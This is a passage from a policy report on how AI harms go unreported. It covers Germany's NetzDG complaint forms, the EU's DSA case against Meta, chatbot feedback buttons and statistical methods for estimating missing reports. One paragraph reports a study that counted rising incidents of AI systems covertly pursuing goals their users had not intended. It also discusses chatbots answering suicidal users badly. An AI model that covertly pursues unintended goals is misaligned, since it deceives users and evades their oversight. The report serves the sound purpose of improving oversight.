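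Beri and Baker's cases give the argument some support, since at least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. But a rule requiring a professional connection might have excluded the two clear outsiders: Harry Markopolos, who warned regulators about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who helped expose water pollution by a California utility.

Much of the argument also confuses the question of whom to listen to with the question of whom to protect. Protection from retaliation has to be limited to people a company can punish, which is a good reason to include contractors, who can lose their contracts. A researcher with leaked documents may not need employment protection, but she does need someone to read them. An overseer could accept evidence from anyone and sort it by content. This would take staff time, but the overseer would not discard a test log because of who sent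 it.

Vague limits do further damage, because people who cannot tell whether they qualify may assume they do not. An information security engineer is probably a covered employee under SB 53, but she cannot be sure until a court rules, and she has the most to lose if she guesses wrong. Protecting every employee who has reasonable cause would remove that doubt while still excluding baseless claims. It would also follow precedent, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most existing whistleblower protections apply to all of an organisation's employees.

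## Reporting harm to the company that runs the product

Most people who see an AI product go wrong are users with no inside knowledge to disclose, and the nearest place for them to complain is usually the product itself. The company decides where to put the report button, what questions to include on the form and which reports to count. The clearest evidence of how much these choices matter comes from social networks in Germany, where one law required three companies to collect the same kind of complaint but let each design its own form.

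### Three complaint forms under one German law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It applied to social networks with more than two million users in Germany and covered 22 existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred and defamation. After a complaint, a network had to remove a manifestly unlawful post within 24 hours and generally had a week to deal with a harder case. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on them every six months. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) examined the first of these reports and the networks' complaint forms.

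NetzDG called for an "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available" complaint procedure but left the design to the companies. Twitter and YouTube added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for flagging posts. On Facebook, the button beside a post offered only the company's own categories, such as nudity, harassment and hate speech. To make a NetzDG complaint, a user had to find a separate link next to the company's legal details or in its Help Center.

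The table combines Heldt's counts with removal figures from *NetzDG-Berichte* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) and *Social networks publish their second transparency reports* (Raab, 2019).

| | Twitter | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the legal form was | In the ordinary flagging menu | In the ordinary flagging menu | Behind a separate link |
| Complaints, January to June 2018 | 264,818 | 214,827 | 886, about 1,704 posts |
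| Items removed or blocked | 28,645 (11%) | 58,297 (27%) | 362 (21%) |
| Complaints, July to December 2018 | 256,462 | 250,957 | 500, about 1,048 posts |
| Items removed or blocked | 23,165 (9%) | 54,644 (22%) | 369 (35%) |

Some news coverage, including Digiday's *‘Before, it was a black box’*, reported that Facebook received 1,704 complaints in the first half of the year. That is the number of posts people complained about, since one Facebook complaint could cover several. By either count, Facebook's total was far lower than those of the other two, although it had the most users.

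Official complaints bodies sent a third of the complaints YouTube received in the second half of 2018. Even without those, YouTube received more than 300 times as many complaints as Facebook, so campaigning by organisations does not explain the gap.

People who found Facebook's form met a second obstacle, a warning that the law could punish false statements. Heldt points out that this rule did not apply to statements made to a private company. The warning may have deterred people with baseless complaints, but it could equally have deterred those who sincerely believed a post was illegal without being certain.

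Facebook told the public that the quality of its complaints had improved, because it removed 35% of the reported posts in the second half of the year, up from 21%. This is the ordeal argument, and the figures support it only weakly. In the first half of the year, YouTube, which had an easy form, had a higher removal rate than Facebook, while Twitter had a lower one. Removal rates also depend on what people post and how strictly each company judges it. Facebook's rate rose mainly because complaints fell, while the number of posts it removed barely changed.

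Facebook also had enough people to read complaints. In mid-2018 it had about 65 staff trained for NetzDG work, or roughly one for every 14 complaints received in six months. Twitter had just over 50, or one for every 5,000 or so complaints.

### Lost or diverted?

Facebook's low count could mean that users gave up, or that they flagged the same posts with the ordinary button instead. In the second case, Facebook received the reports but left them out of its legal figures.

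Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, took this view when it fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019. According to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019), the office found the legal form "too hidden" and concluded that Facebook's design steered people towards the ordinary button. Most complaints about unlawful posts therefore came through that button, so the published total covered only a fraction of them. CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019) also calls Facebook's presentation of the figures distorted.

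The fine was for incomplete figures, not for the form itself. Facebook called the law unclear and said it might appeal, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). A document from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, shows that the fine was still not final at the end of May 2020. It was also the only fine to have resulted from about 1,440 proceedings under the law.

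Diversion more plausibly explains most of the gap, because the ordinary button was much easier to find. How much harm the diversion did depends on the post. The crimes in the law overlapped heavily with Facebook's own rules, and if a post broke those rules, Facebook removed it worldwide, whereas a successful legal complaint might only have blocked it in Germany. For someone reporting an obvious threat, the ordinary button may have worked at least as well.

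An ordinary report to Facebook worked badly for a post that broke German law but not Facebook's rules. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) explains that such a report "does not trigger legal review". Staff checked the post only against the company's rules, so the person who reported it might have concluded that it was lawful when nobody had considered whether it was.

In every case, the regulator could not tell how many people had complained of a crime, or how quickly Facebook had dealt with their complaints. The regulator also had its own channel for reporting networks that failed to delete illegal content in time. It expected 25,000 of these reports a year but received only 704 in the first. The Library of Congress suggests that one reason was that the law exempted many smaller platforms and messaging apps. Diversion to Facebook's ordinary report button may also have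 contributed, because someone who had used only that button had little reason to think that Facebook had missed a legal deadline.

### What happened after Facebook moved the form

In the second half of 2020, Facebook began putting a link to the legal form beside each post. By the first half of 2021, everyone in Germany could use it, with or without an account. The form filled in the post's address automatically, added contact details for anyone who had signed in, and marked which questions were optional.

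Facebook received 77,671 legal reports in those six months, about 155 times as many as in the second half of 2018. Complaints bodies sent 13,642 of them and other people sent 64,029. Growing public awareness of the law and changes in what people posted could explain some of the rise over the two and a half years between the two periods, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

Users of the new form still had to state which sections of the Criminal Code the post had violated and why. This is daunting for anyone but a lawyer, but tens of thousands of people completed this step, so the form's earlier position had evidently been the bigger obstacle.

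The rise does not show whether the missing complaints of 2018 were lost or made through the ordinary button, since the new reporters might have used that button before. A better test would compare the number of ordinary flags in Germany before and after the move. A drop about as large as the rise in legal reports would mean that people had mostly switched buttons, while a steady number would mean that the link had brought in reports Facebook would otherwise never have received. A company that moves its report button can easily run this test if it counts both kinds of report.

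### The EU's rule and the case against Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now sets rules for report forms across the Union. Article 16 applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store content their users supply. They must let anyone report illegal content electronically, through a mechanism that is easy to find and use. The form has to make it possible to give:

- reasons for thinking the content is illegal;
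- its exact location, such as a web address;
- a name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the report is made in good faith.

If the reporter leaves contact details, the company must confirm receipt, tell her what it decided and explain how she can challenge the decision. It must also tell her if it used automated tools to process the report or reach the decision. A person who reports an illegal post to Facebook therefore has a stronger right to an answer than a person who complains to a regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act.

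In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken these rules on both Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). EUbusiness reported that the Commission thought Meta imposed unnecessary steps and extra demands on people flagging illegal content, and used "dark patterns", or deceptive designs. The Commission warned that these could confuse and deter people. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

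The dispute ended on 30 November 2026 without a fine. The Commission accepted a set of promises from Meta, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) gives the details:

- People will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.
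- The form will fill in some details, including names and web addresses, for people who have logged in.
- Reporters will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, and will not have to supply a legal explanation.
- Meta will clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks its own rules.
- It will remove "emotionally manipulative" wording, including messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before reporting.

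These changes reduce all three kinds of burden. The categories mean people don't need to know the law, the completed fields save time, and removing the advice about lawyers gives people one less reason to be afraid. The good-faith statement serves a purpose, since Article 16 itself requires it, but suggesting that people hire a lawyer before reporting a scam is much closer to sludge.

Little in the list is technically new. Facebook built a German form in 2021 that opened from a link beside the post and filled in the same kinds of detail. The Commission's finding four years later suggests that the company did not keep this easier design, or extend it across the EU, until a regulator pressed it to.

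It is still unknown whether the changes will work. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that people "no longer need to click up to 20 times", but Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes. Two clicks may also measure only how quickly people reach the form, and some could still give up partway through it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, writes that the Commission will watch how the tools work in practice. It would need completion rates as well as click counts to do that.

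Three days after accepting Meta's promises, the Commission accused the company of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. One of its complaints is that Meta gave people inadequate tools for reporting these advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants users to be able to report large numbers of them easily. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

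### When the harm is a chatbot's answer

Chatbots commonly have a thumbs-down button under each answer. Using it takes fewer clicks than any reporting process Meta has promised, but it was designed for rating answers, and people press it when a chatbot gets a date wrong, writes a dull poem or refuses a request. Unless the company then asks what was wrong, it has to read the conversation to tell a disappointing answer from a dangerous one.

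Suppose a company receives a million thumbs-down ratings in a month, 50 of them for answers that encouraged self-harm. If its staff read a random 1% of the ratings, they will read 10,000 conversations and still have about a 60% chance of missing all 50. Asking users to choose between "wrong", "unhelpful" and "dangerous" would let staff read the "dangerous" ratings first. Some users would choose the wrong category or none, so the company would still need to search the rest.

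A separate safety or legal form solves that problem but can recreate Facebook's. OpenAI, for example, has a form for copyright complaints under the EU's code of practice. An author who sees ChatGPT reproduce pages of her book might never look for that form, because the thumbs-down button is right in front of her. If she uses the button instead, the people who handle copyright won't hear from her unless the company passes her rating on. The German figures suggest it would be better to have one button beside the answer that leads to every kind of report, and to have the company sort the reports.

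Chatbots also differ from social networks in who can report harm, so German experience may not apply to them. Thousands of people may see an illegal post, and any of them can report it. Often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and probably nobody else can report it. That person may be a child, or may be too attached to the chatbot to regard the answer as harmful.

The conversation also has no public URL to copy. An in-app form can attach the conversation automatically, which saves effort as Facebook's pre-filled fields do. But the rest of the conversation may include the user's medical history or her complaints about her husband. She may be more willing to report one answer if she can send only that answer and see exactly what the company will receive.

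Some of the people harmed, like the rejected job applicant and the girls in Almendralejo, have no account. They need a public web form, like the one Facebook opened to Germans without accounts. The form has to accept a description of the harm in place of a link to a conversation.

A report can also reach the wrong company. When a mother uses the report button in a small companion app, her report goes to the app's owner, which may be paying another firm for the underlying model. The owner can change its instructions to the model or block certain topics. But if the fault lies in the model, other apps built on it may have the same problem, and their users stay exposed unless the owner tells the model's developer.

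An auditor can check most of this from outside by following a realistic case, as in the burden audit. She would start from a troubling answer and record how many clicks it takes to report, whether the form has a category for danger, what data the form sends with the report, and whether anyone replies. She would then try to report the same answer from a browser without logging in. She would need the company's help with the hardest thing to test, which is whether a person or only a program reads the report.

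### What the company has to pass on

Companies have no legal duty to pass on most complaints they receive, except in the most serious cases. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the police or judicial authorities. The AI Act also requires some providers to report serious incidents, which they may first learn about from a user's complaint. If the company files that complaint among many poor ratings, the incident may never reach the AI Office.

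How far the DSA applies to chatbots is less clear. Article 16 concerns content that users supply, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. On a companion app where users design characters and publish them for others, a character's description is probably user content, so the company would have to offer a form for reporting it. The messages the character writes in a private conversation may not be covered. Article 16 is also limited to illegal content, so it would not cover terrible advice that breaks no law.

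The DSA requires most hosting services to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, sorted by the type of illegal content alleged, and on what they did in response. Common templates now make companies easier to compare, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Gollatz and colleagues found in the German reports. They also asked what could be learned from the totals if users faced different obstacles to reporting on each platform. Templates don't resolve that problem, because a company can still have a low total if people flag illegal posts as breaches of its own rules rather than as illegal content.

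A company's figures on chatbot harm reports would be useful only if it published how many reports arrived by each route, how many a person read and how many led to a change. It would also have to say when it moved or reworded a reporting form, so that readers did not mistake a resulting rise in reports for a rise in harm.

### A company's mixed motives

One worry about companies' own reporting forms is that a firm has little reason to collect evidence against itself. The usual reply is that it needs complaints to fix its product. Facebook's behaviour in Germany is consistent with both views. It clearly wanted to hear about bad posts, since it put a report button beside each one, but it put the button that created legal duties elsewhere.

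Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer the first kind of report. Heldt explains that checking a post against national criminal law takes more skilled staff than checking it against company rules, which are the same everywhere. A legal notice can also increase a platform's legal risk because, as European Interest's *Commission* notes, platforms lose their exemption from liability if they know about illegal content and fail to act promptly. Heldt declines to guess why Facebook hid its form, and a hurried team that added the legal link as an afterthought could have produced the same design.

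An AI company faces a similar choice. A thumbs-down helps it improve the model without obliging it to act, but a written report that its chatbot encouraged a boy to hurt himself is the kind of record that McGregor observed companies avoid keeping.

The argument that companies need reports is strongest when a fault annoys paying customers and engineers can repair it. A chatbot that invents legal cases will lose the lawyers who use it, so its maker has a strong reason to make complaining easy. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when the company profits from what causes it. Meta loses advertising revenue when it takes down a scam advertisement, at least in the short run. The maker of a companion app might count it as success when users can't stop talking to the app.

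Ruben Hofmann, a lawyer who spoke to Digiday about the German law, suggested that a neutral body make the decisions instead of the company. Technology companies would pay for it and the government would oversee it. This body could judge reports more fairly, but only the reports it received, and the companies would still control the buttons people use to report. A regulator could start checking whether a chatbot company discourages reports by comparing the number of clicks needed to rate an answer with the number needed to report it as dangerous.

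## How to estimate missing reports

A report button that is easy to find brings in more reports, but it does not show how many are still missing. The expected number of reports is the product of exposure ($N$), harm rate ($h$) and reporting rate ($r$):

$$E[R] = N \times h \times r$$

The overseer can count reports and can sometimes get exposure, $N$, from sales or usage figures. Dividing reports by $N$ gives $h \times r$, but the overseer cannot work out $h$ and $r$ separately from this product, even after collecting the same kind of complaint for another ten years.

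### When fewer reports mean more harm

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses the same software in two districts.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Complaints | 20 | 12 |

Suppose an overseer has 16 days of inspection time and divides it in proportion to complaints. Northside gets ten days and Southside six. If the overseer divided it in proportion to wrong decisions instead, Northside would get four days and Southside twelve.

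A fivefold difference in reporting rates may look far-fetched, but modest differences at each of the six stages between a harm and the overseer's records are enough to produce it. If 68% of Northside's cases survive each stage, $0.68^6$, or about 10%, survive all six. If 52% of Southside's do, the result is $0.52^6$, or about 2%. An auditor looking at any one stage might not think the gap very serious. (Each percentage has to refer to the cases that survived the stage before.)

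*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) tests a way to correct for missing reports, using flood reports to New York's 311 line. Floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together, so an area with no reports has probably flooded too if the areas around it reported flooding. If the city used the corrected estimates, it would divide its resources more in line with population and would not neglect poorer and less white neighbourhoods. Most AI harms do not spread between neighbouring areas, so this method would seldom work for them.

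Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare public reports of AI incidents with a fuller record, because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies mainly on news. From 2019 to early 2025, the two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The AIID had no driverless-car incidents in 54% of months, while California had at least one collision every month. The comparison is slightly unfair because the AIID also covers cars outside California and was never meant to record every minor collision. Still, the AIID would have been little help in judging when collisions were becoming more common.

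### Ask the public

A survey can estimate the reporting rate because it reaches people whether or not they complained. Suppose a regulator covers a million adults and receives 400 complaints a year about automated decisions. It surveys 2,000 adults at random, and 40 of them, or 2%, describe a decision that would have justified a complaint. That suggests 20,000 cases in the population, of which the 400 complaints are also 2%. Allowing for sampling error, the reporting rate could be from about 1.5% to 2.7%.

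The calculation depends on people recognising the harm, remembering when it happened and judging it roughly as the regulator would. The rejected applicant in New York would answer "no", because she doesn't know that software screened her. A survey therefore misses harms that victims never detect or trace to AI.

Overseers who cannot afford a survey can use a reporting rate from another field. Mengesha and colleagues try this with a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received some 42,000 complaints about this fraud in 2024. If 4.8% of victims complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, as Anderson found for consumer fraud in general, there were around 850,000 victims, about 20 times the number of complaints.

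But Anderson's latest survey was in 2017, and losses in the FBI's complaints averaged about $138,000. Losses that large probably made victims more likely to complain. At the highest rate Raval found, 144 complaints per 1,000 victims, the estimate falls to about 290,000. Mengesha and colleagues did not consider their figure reliable enough to classify the trend.

### Count repeat reports of the same event

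When a tree falls in a New York street, several people may report it. City agencies log these duplicates to manage their work. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows that the duplicates also reveal the reporting rate.

The first report proves that the incident exists. From then until the city inspects or repairs the damage, a researcher can count how quickly further reports arrive:

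$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\text{repeat reports}}{\text{days observed after the first report}}$$

If people report independently and at a steady rate of $\lambda$ reports per day, the average wait for the first report is $1/\lambda$ days. The chance that nobody reports an incident lasting $T$ days is $e^{-\lambda T}$.

Suppose a set of incidents produces 40 repeat reports over a combined 200 days. The rate is 0.2 a day, so the average wait for a first report is five days. An incident that lasts ten days has about a 14% chance ($e^{-2}$) of never being reported to the city. If the city knows of 860 such incidents, about 1,000 probably happened.

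Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version, which accounts for the type and seriousness of each problem, to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, while problems with roots, sewers or pavements went unreported for 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. People reported problems faster in areas that were denser and richer and had more graduates and white residents. These associations were modest and do not show that these characteristics caused faster reporting. For example, an area whose share of white residents was one standard deviation higher had a reporting rate about 6% higher.

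Areas with faster reporting had slightly fewer known incidents per tree, so a researcher who took a high count per tree as a sign of eager reporters would have wrongly concluded that people in these areas were less eager to report.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, because the storm's timing showed roughly when the damage occurred. Predicted and actual reporting delays had a correlation of 0.88 when incidents were grouped by predicted delay, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups of incidents than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

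The method needs several independent witnesses, and Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Most of the AI harms in this field are similarly private, since often only one person sees a chatbot's answer or receives a rejection. The method could work for a fake celebrity advertisement that thousands of people see, or for a software fault that many users report separately. Even then, it can only estimate harms that somebody could have noticed.

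News articles are a poor substitute for independent witnesses because journalists follow up each other's stories. The AIID's 75 driverless-car incidents had 565 media reports, an average of 7.5 each. If those reports were independent, fewer than one incident in 1,000 would have escaped notice, but California's records show that many collisions never reached the AIID.

### Compare two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two lists by looking at how much they overlap. Biologists use it to count animals. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group uses it to estimate how many victims of violence appear in no record at all, according to HRDAG's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*. The simplest formula is

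$$\hat{H} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of cases on both.

Suppose a regulator knows of 200 people harmed by a faulty benefits system, a legal charity knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The regulator has heard from 30 of the charity's 150 clients, or 20%. If that rate holds for everyone harmed, the regulator's 200 cases are a fifth of the total, so the system has harmed about 1,000 people. The two lists contain 320 different people, which leaves about 680 on neither.

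Both lists have to cover the same harms over the same period, and somebody has to match the names correctly. The hardest condition to meet is independence, meaning that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If the charity helps its clients complain to the regulator, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this often happens in public health and demography. The estimate comes out too high if people on one list are less likely to be on the other, as with injured children in hospital and police records.

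Two databases that draw on the same news stories fail the test badly. Suppose 1,000 harms occur and newspapers cover 100 of them. One database picks up 80 of the 100 and the other picks up 70, with 56 in common. The formula gives

$$\frac{80 \times 70}{56} = 100$$

If two databases find incidents only through the news, and the news covers a tenth of harms, an estimate based on their overlap can correctly count the harms that made the news but will be only a tenth of the number that happened. The AIID and the OECD's monitor are in roughly this position, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. A large overlap between them could easily be mistaken for evidence that few incidents are missing.

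Lists from separate sources can still tend to include the same cases. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes a cancer registry that uses hospital records and death certificates, which are both more likely to include severe cases. A partial remedy is to assume the lists are independent only among similar cases, as *drpop* (2021) describes for patients in the same location.

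The same idea works for severity. Suppose there are 200 severe harms and 800 mild ones, and two lists each catch half of the severe harms and 5% of the mild ones. Each list has 140 cases, and 52 are on both. Pooling all the cases gives an estimate of about 377 harms. Estimating each group separately gives the correct 200 severe and 800 mild harms, but the estimate for mild harms depends on an overlap of only two cases. If chance had made the overlap four, the estimate for mild harms would have been 400.

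Better pairs of lists would come from institutions that learn of harm in different ways. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public data with private data from policyholders. The private data could serve as a second list beside a news database, because a company can claim on its insurance without talking to a journalist. That list would include few harms to people who neither hold a policy nor sue a policyholder.

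### Inspect at random

An overseer with access to an AI system's decisions can check a random sample of them, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose a regulator examines 500 of an employer's 100,000 automated rejections and finds that 15, or 3%, were wrong. This implies about 3,000 wrong rejections in total. If 60 applicants complained with good reason, the reporting rate is about 2%, or roughly 1.2% to 3.3% after allowing for sampling error. Unlike a survey, this method can find harms that victims don't know about.

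The sample has to be random, because inspectors who only follow up complaints learn how many complaints are valid, but not how many harms went unreported. Inspectors also have to be able to recognise faults. For example, an estimate based on New York City's own review of hiring-tool audits would have been far lower than one based on the state auditors' review of the same companies.

*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York 311 reports with about a million inspection ratings of conditions such as streets, parks and rat infestations. Some rat inspections were responses to complaints, but the records did not show which. The researchers kept only rat inspections in areas where the city had checked many buildings in the same week, which suggested inspectors were working block by block.

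A model that used only residents' reports predicted conditions poorly, with a correlation of 0.10 between its predictions and the inspection ratings. Adding earlier inspection ratings raised the correlation to 0.53. But the reports-only model was better at predicting future reports, so an overseer that judged the models on that would have picked the one that was worse at predicting conditions. Richer, whiter and better-educated neighbourhoods reported more than others with equally bad conditions.

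Inspection data covered only five of the 139 types of problem. Balachandar and colleagues assumed that people report the other 134 in much the same way as those five. An AI regulator that estimates a reporting rate from inspections of hiring tools should be wary of applying it to chatbots.

A company can do something similar with its own conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) identified conversations with the chatbot Claude that could disempower the user, then compared their share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations. To estimate a reporting rate, the company would also have to count harmful conversations that users did not rate.

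### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues found two AIID entries for 2024 about chatbots responding badly to American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. There were twelve for 2025, six times as many.

Six of the twelve entries for 2025 described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. Two of the broader stories account for almost all of the thousands of harms that the researchers attributed to that year's entries.

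They then built a separate estimate from usage data:

1. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
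3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiplying these together gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these figures, harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, so these conversations had probably become safer. But the number of AIID entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6-fold, perhaps because journalists had become more interested, and a reader of the AIID might have concluded that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

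"Harm" here means a bad response, and most bad responses presumably did not lead to an injury. The 60% figure comes from tests on "challenging" conversations, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so their finding that conversations became safer depends entirely on that share. The share comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the researchers extended to every competitor.

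Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation was falling while exposure rose, and a 9.8% probability that both were rising. They treated the remaining 31.6% as unclassifiable. This level of doubt is sensible, and the direction of the trend is more believable than the count of 4 million.

### When a trend is safer than a level

An overseer that does not know the reporting rate may still be able to tell whether a system is becoming more harmful. Comparing two years gives

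$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, it doesn't affect the estimated change in the harm rate (harm per use), however low it is. Suppose complaints rise from 200 to 300 while use of the system doubles. With a stable reporting rate, the harm rate has fallen by a quarter. It has fallen by half if victims have become 50% more likely to report, and risen by 50% if they have become half as likely.

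Reporting rates can change suddenly, as they seem to have done when the FTC replaced its complaint website. An overseer should therefore mark on its charts every change to its reporting form, publicity or categories, and compare figures from before and after a change only if it has corrected for that change.

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the national road safety regulator, so the reporting rate is more likely to hold steady. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to fewer than six. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the crash rate still fell unless that estimate is far too high.

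Where reporting is voluntary, researchers sometimes try to correct for public attention. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users had not intended. Between October 2025 and March 2026, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest alone would not easily explain the rise in incidents. But the comparison does not adjust for growth in the number of people using AI agents, so it cannot show that each agent was behaving worse.

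A correction for missing reports is only as reliable as the data it uses. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the number of deepfake incidents for Google searches and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After the adjustment, the sharp rise appeared to start in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. They measured popularity by how many programmers had bookmarked the software with a "star", which is a poor proxy for the number of deepfakes people made.

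### When to give no estimate

To estimate missing reports, Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. They give no estimate if the experts cannot agree or if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest.

They gave no estimate for wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, but its list probably included only cases that reached a court or the press. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody keeps a systematic count of searches by state and local police, who make most of them. The number of wrongful arrests could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

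Very small counts are another reason to stop. The program that Mengesha and colleagues use to search incident databases does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches. By that rule, the AIID's two entries for 2024 were too few to show a trend in chatbot harm, and the researchers needed the usage data to assess one.

Declining to estimate the number of missing reports does not mean that the harm is rare, and an overseer need not wait for an estimate before acting. One documented wrongful arrest is reason enough to investigate the police department that made it. The lack of an estimate can also show what data to collect next, which in this case is a log of searches and the arrests that followed.

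### Reading a rise, a fall or silence

A rise in complaints means that more people are reporting. If an overseer verifies the new cases and removes duplicates, it can also raise its minimum estimate of harm. The rise does not show that the AI system has become more dangerous, because more people may be using it or the complaint form may have become easier to complete. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, so the company with the most entries may simply be the one that discloses the most.

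A fall in complaints is welcome only if other evidence also points to less harm. If random inspections find the same share of wrong decisions as before and use of the system has not dropped, harm has not fallen and people are reporting less of it. The overseer should then run test cases through its own complaint channel. If inspections also find fewer errors, the overseer has good reason to think the system has improved.

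An overseer that receives no complaints can estimate an upper limit on the number of harms only if it knows something about the reporting rate. If each harm independently leads to a complaint with probability $r$, the chance of receiving none from $H$ harms is about $e^{-Hr}$, which drops below 5% once $H$ exceeds $3/r$. New York's agency received no complaints about hiring tools in the first fourteen months. If at least 1% of violations led to a complaint, there were probably fewer than 300 violations, but if only one in 10,000 did, there could have been 30,000. If applicants could not tell that software had screened them, the reporting rate was close to zero and the lack of complaints sets no useful limit.

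## How to lower the cost of reporting and cope with more reports

Once an overseer has found where it loses reports, it has to choose a fix that addresses the cause. A shorter form won't help an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, nor will a publicity campaign help an engineer who fears for her job. Fixes that work will also bring in more reports, and some overseers already receive more than they can comfortably read.

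### Learning costs: one entry point and a timely link

Members of the public should be able to describe an AI harm in one place and let the overseer work out who handles it. The mother whose son used a companion app would not then have to know which company made the underlying model. But a single entry point is not enough. New York's 311 line is one number for the whole city, and it sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. Staff also need a routing guide written in the words callers use, and someone has to check that each case arrives.

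Separate reporting channels or forms may serve professionals better. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) drew lessons from nine American industries. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. MedWatch, the drug safety system, uses different formats for different reporters within one main system. An AI regulator could copy MedWatch by offering one form for clinicians, another for software vendors and a plain one for everyone else.

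Additional reporting channels seem to add information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports. But a bird strike is much easier to notice than a biased hiring score, so an AI channel is unlikely to receive reports of anywhere near 91% of incidents.

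The other way to reduce learning costs is to notify people when the harm occurs. Notices that only inform people have a poor record, as the trials of tax-credit messages showed. Facebook's link beside each post did far better, probably because it led straight to the form. A rejection email could likewise link to a complaint form already filled in with the names of the employer and the tool.

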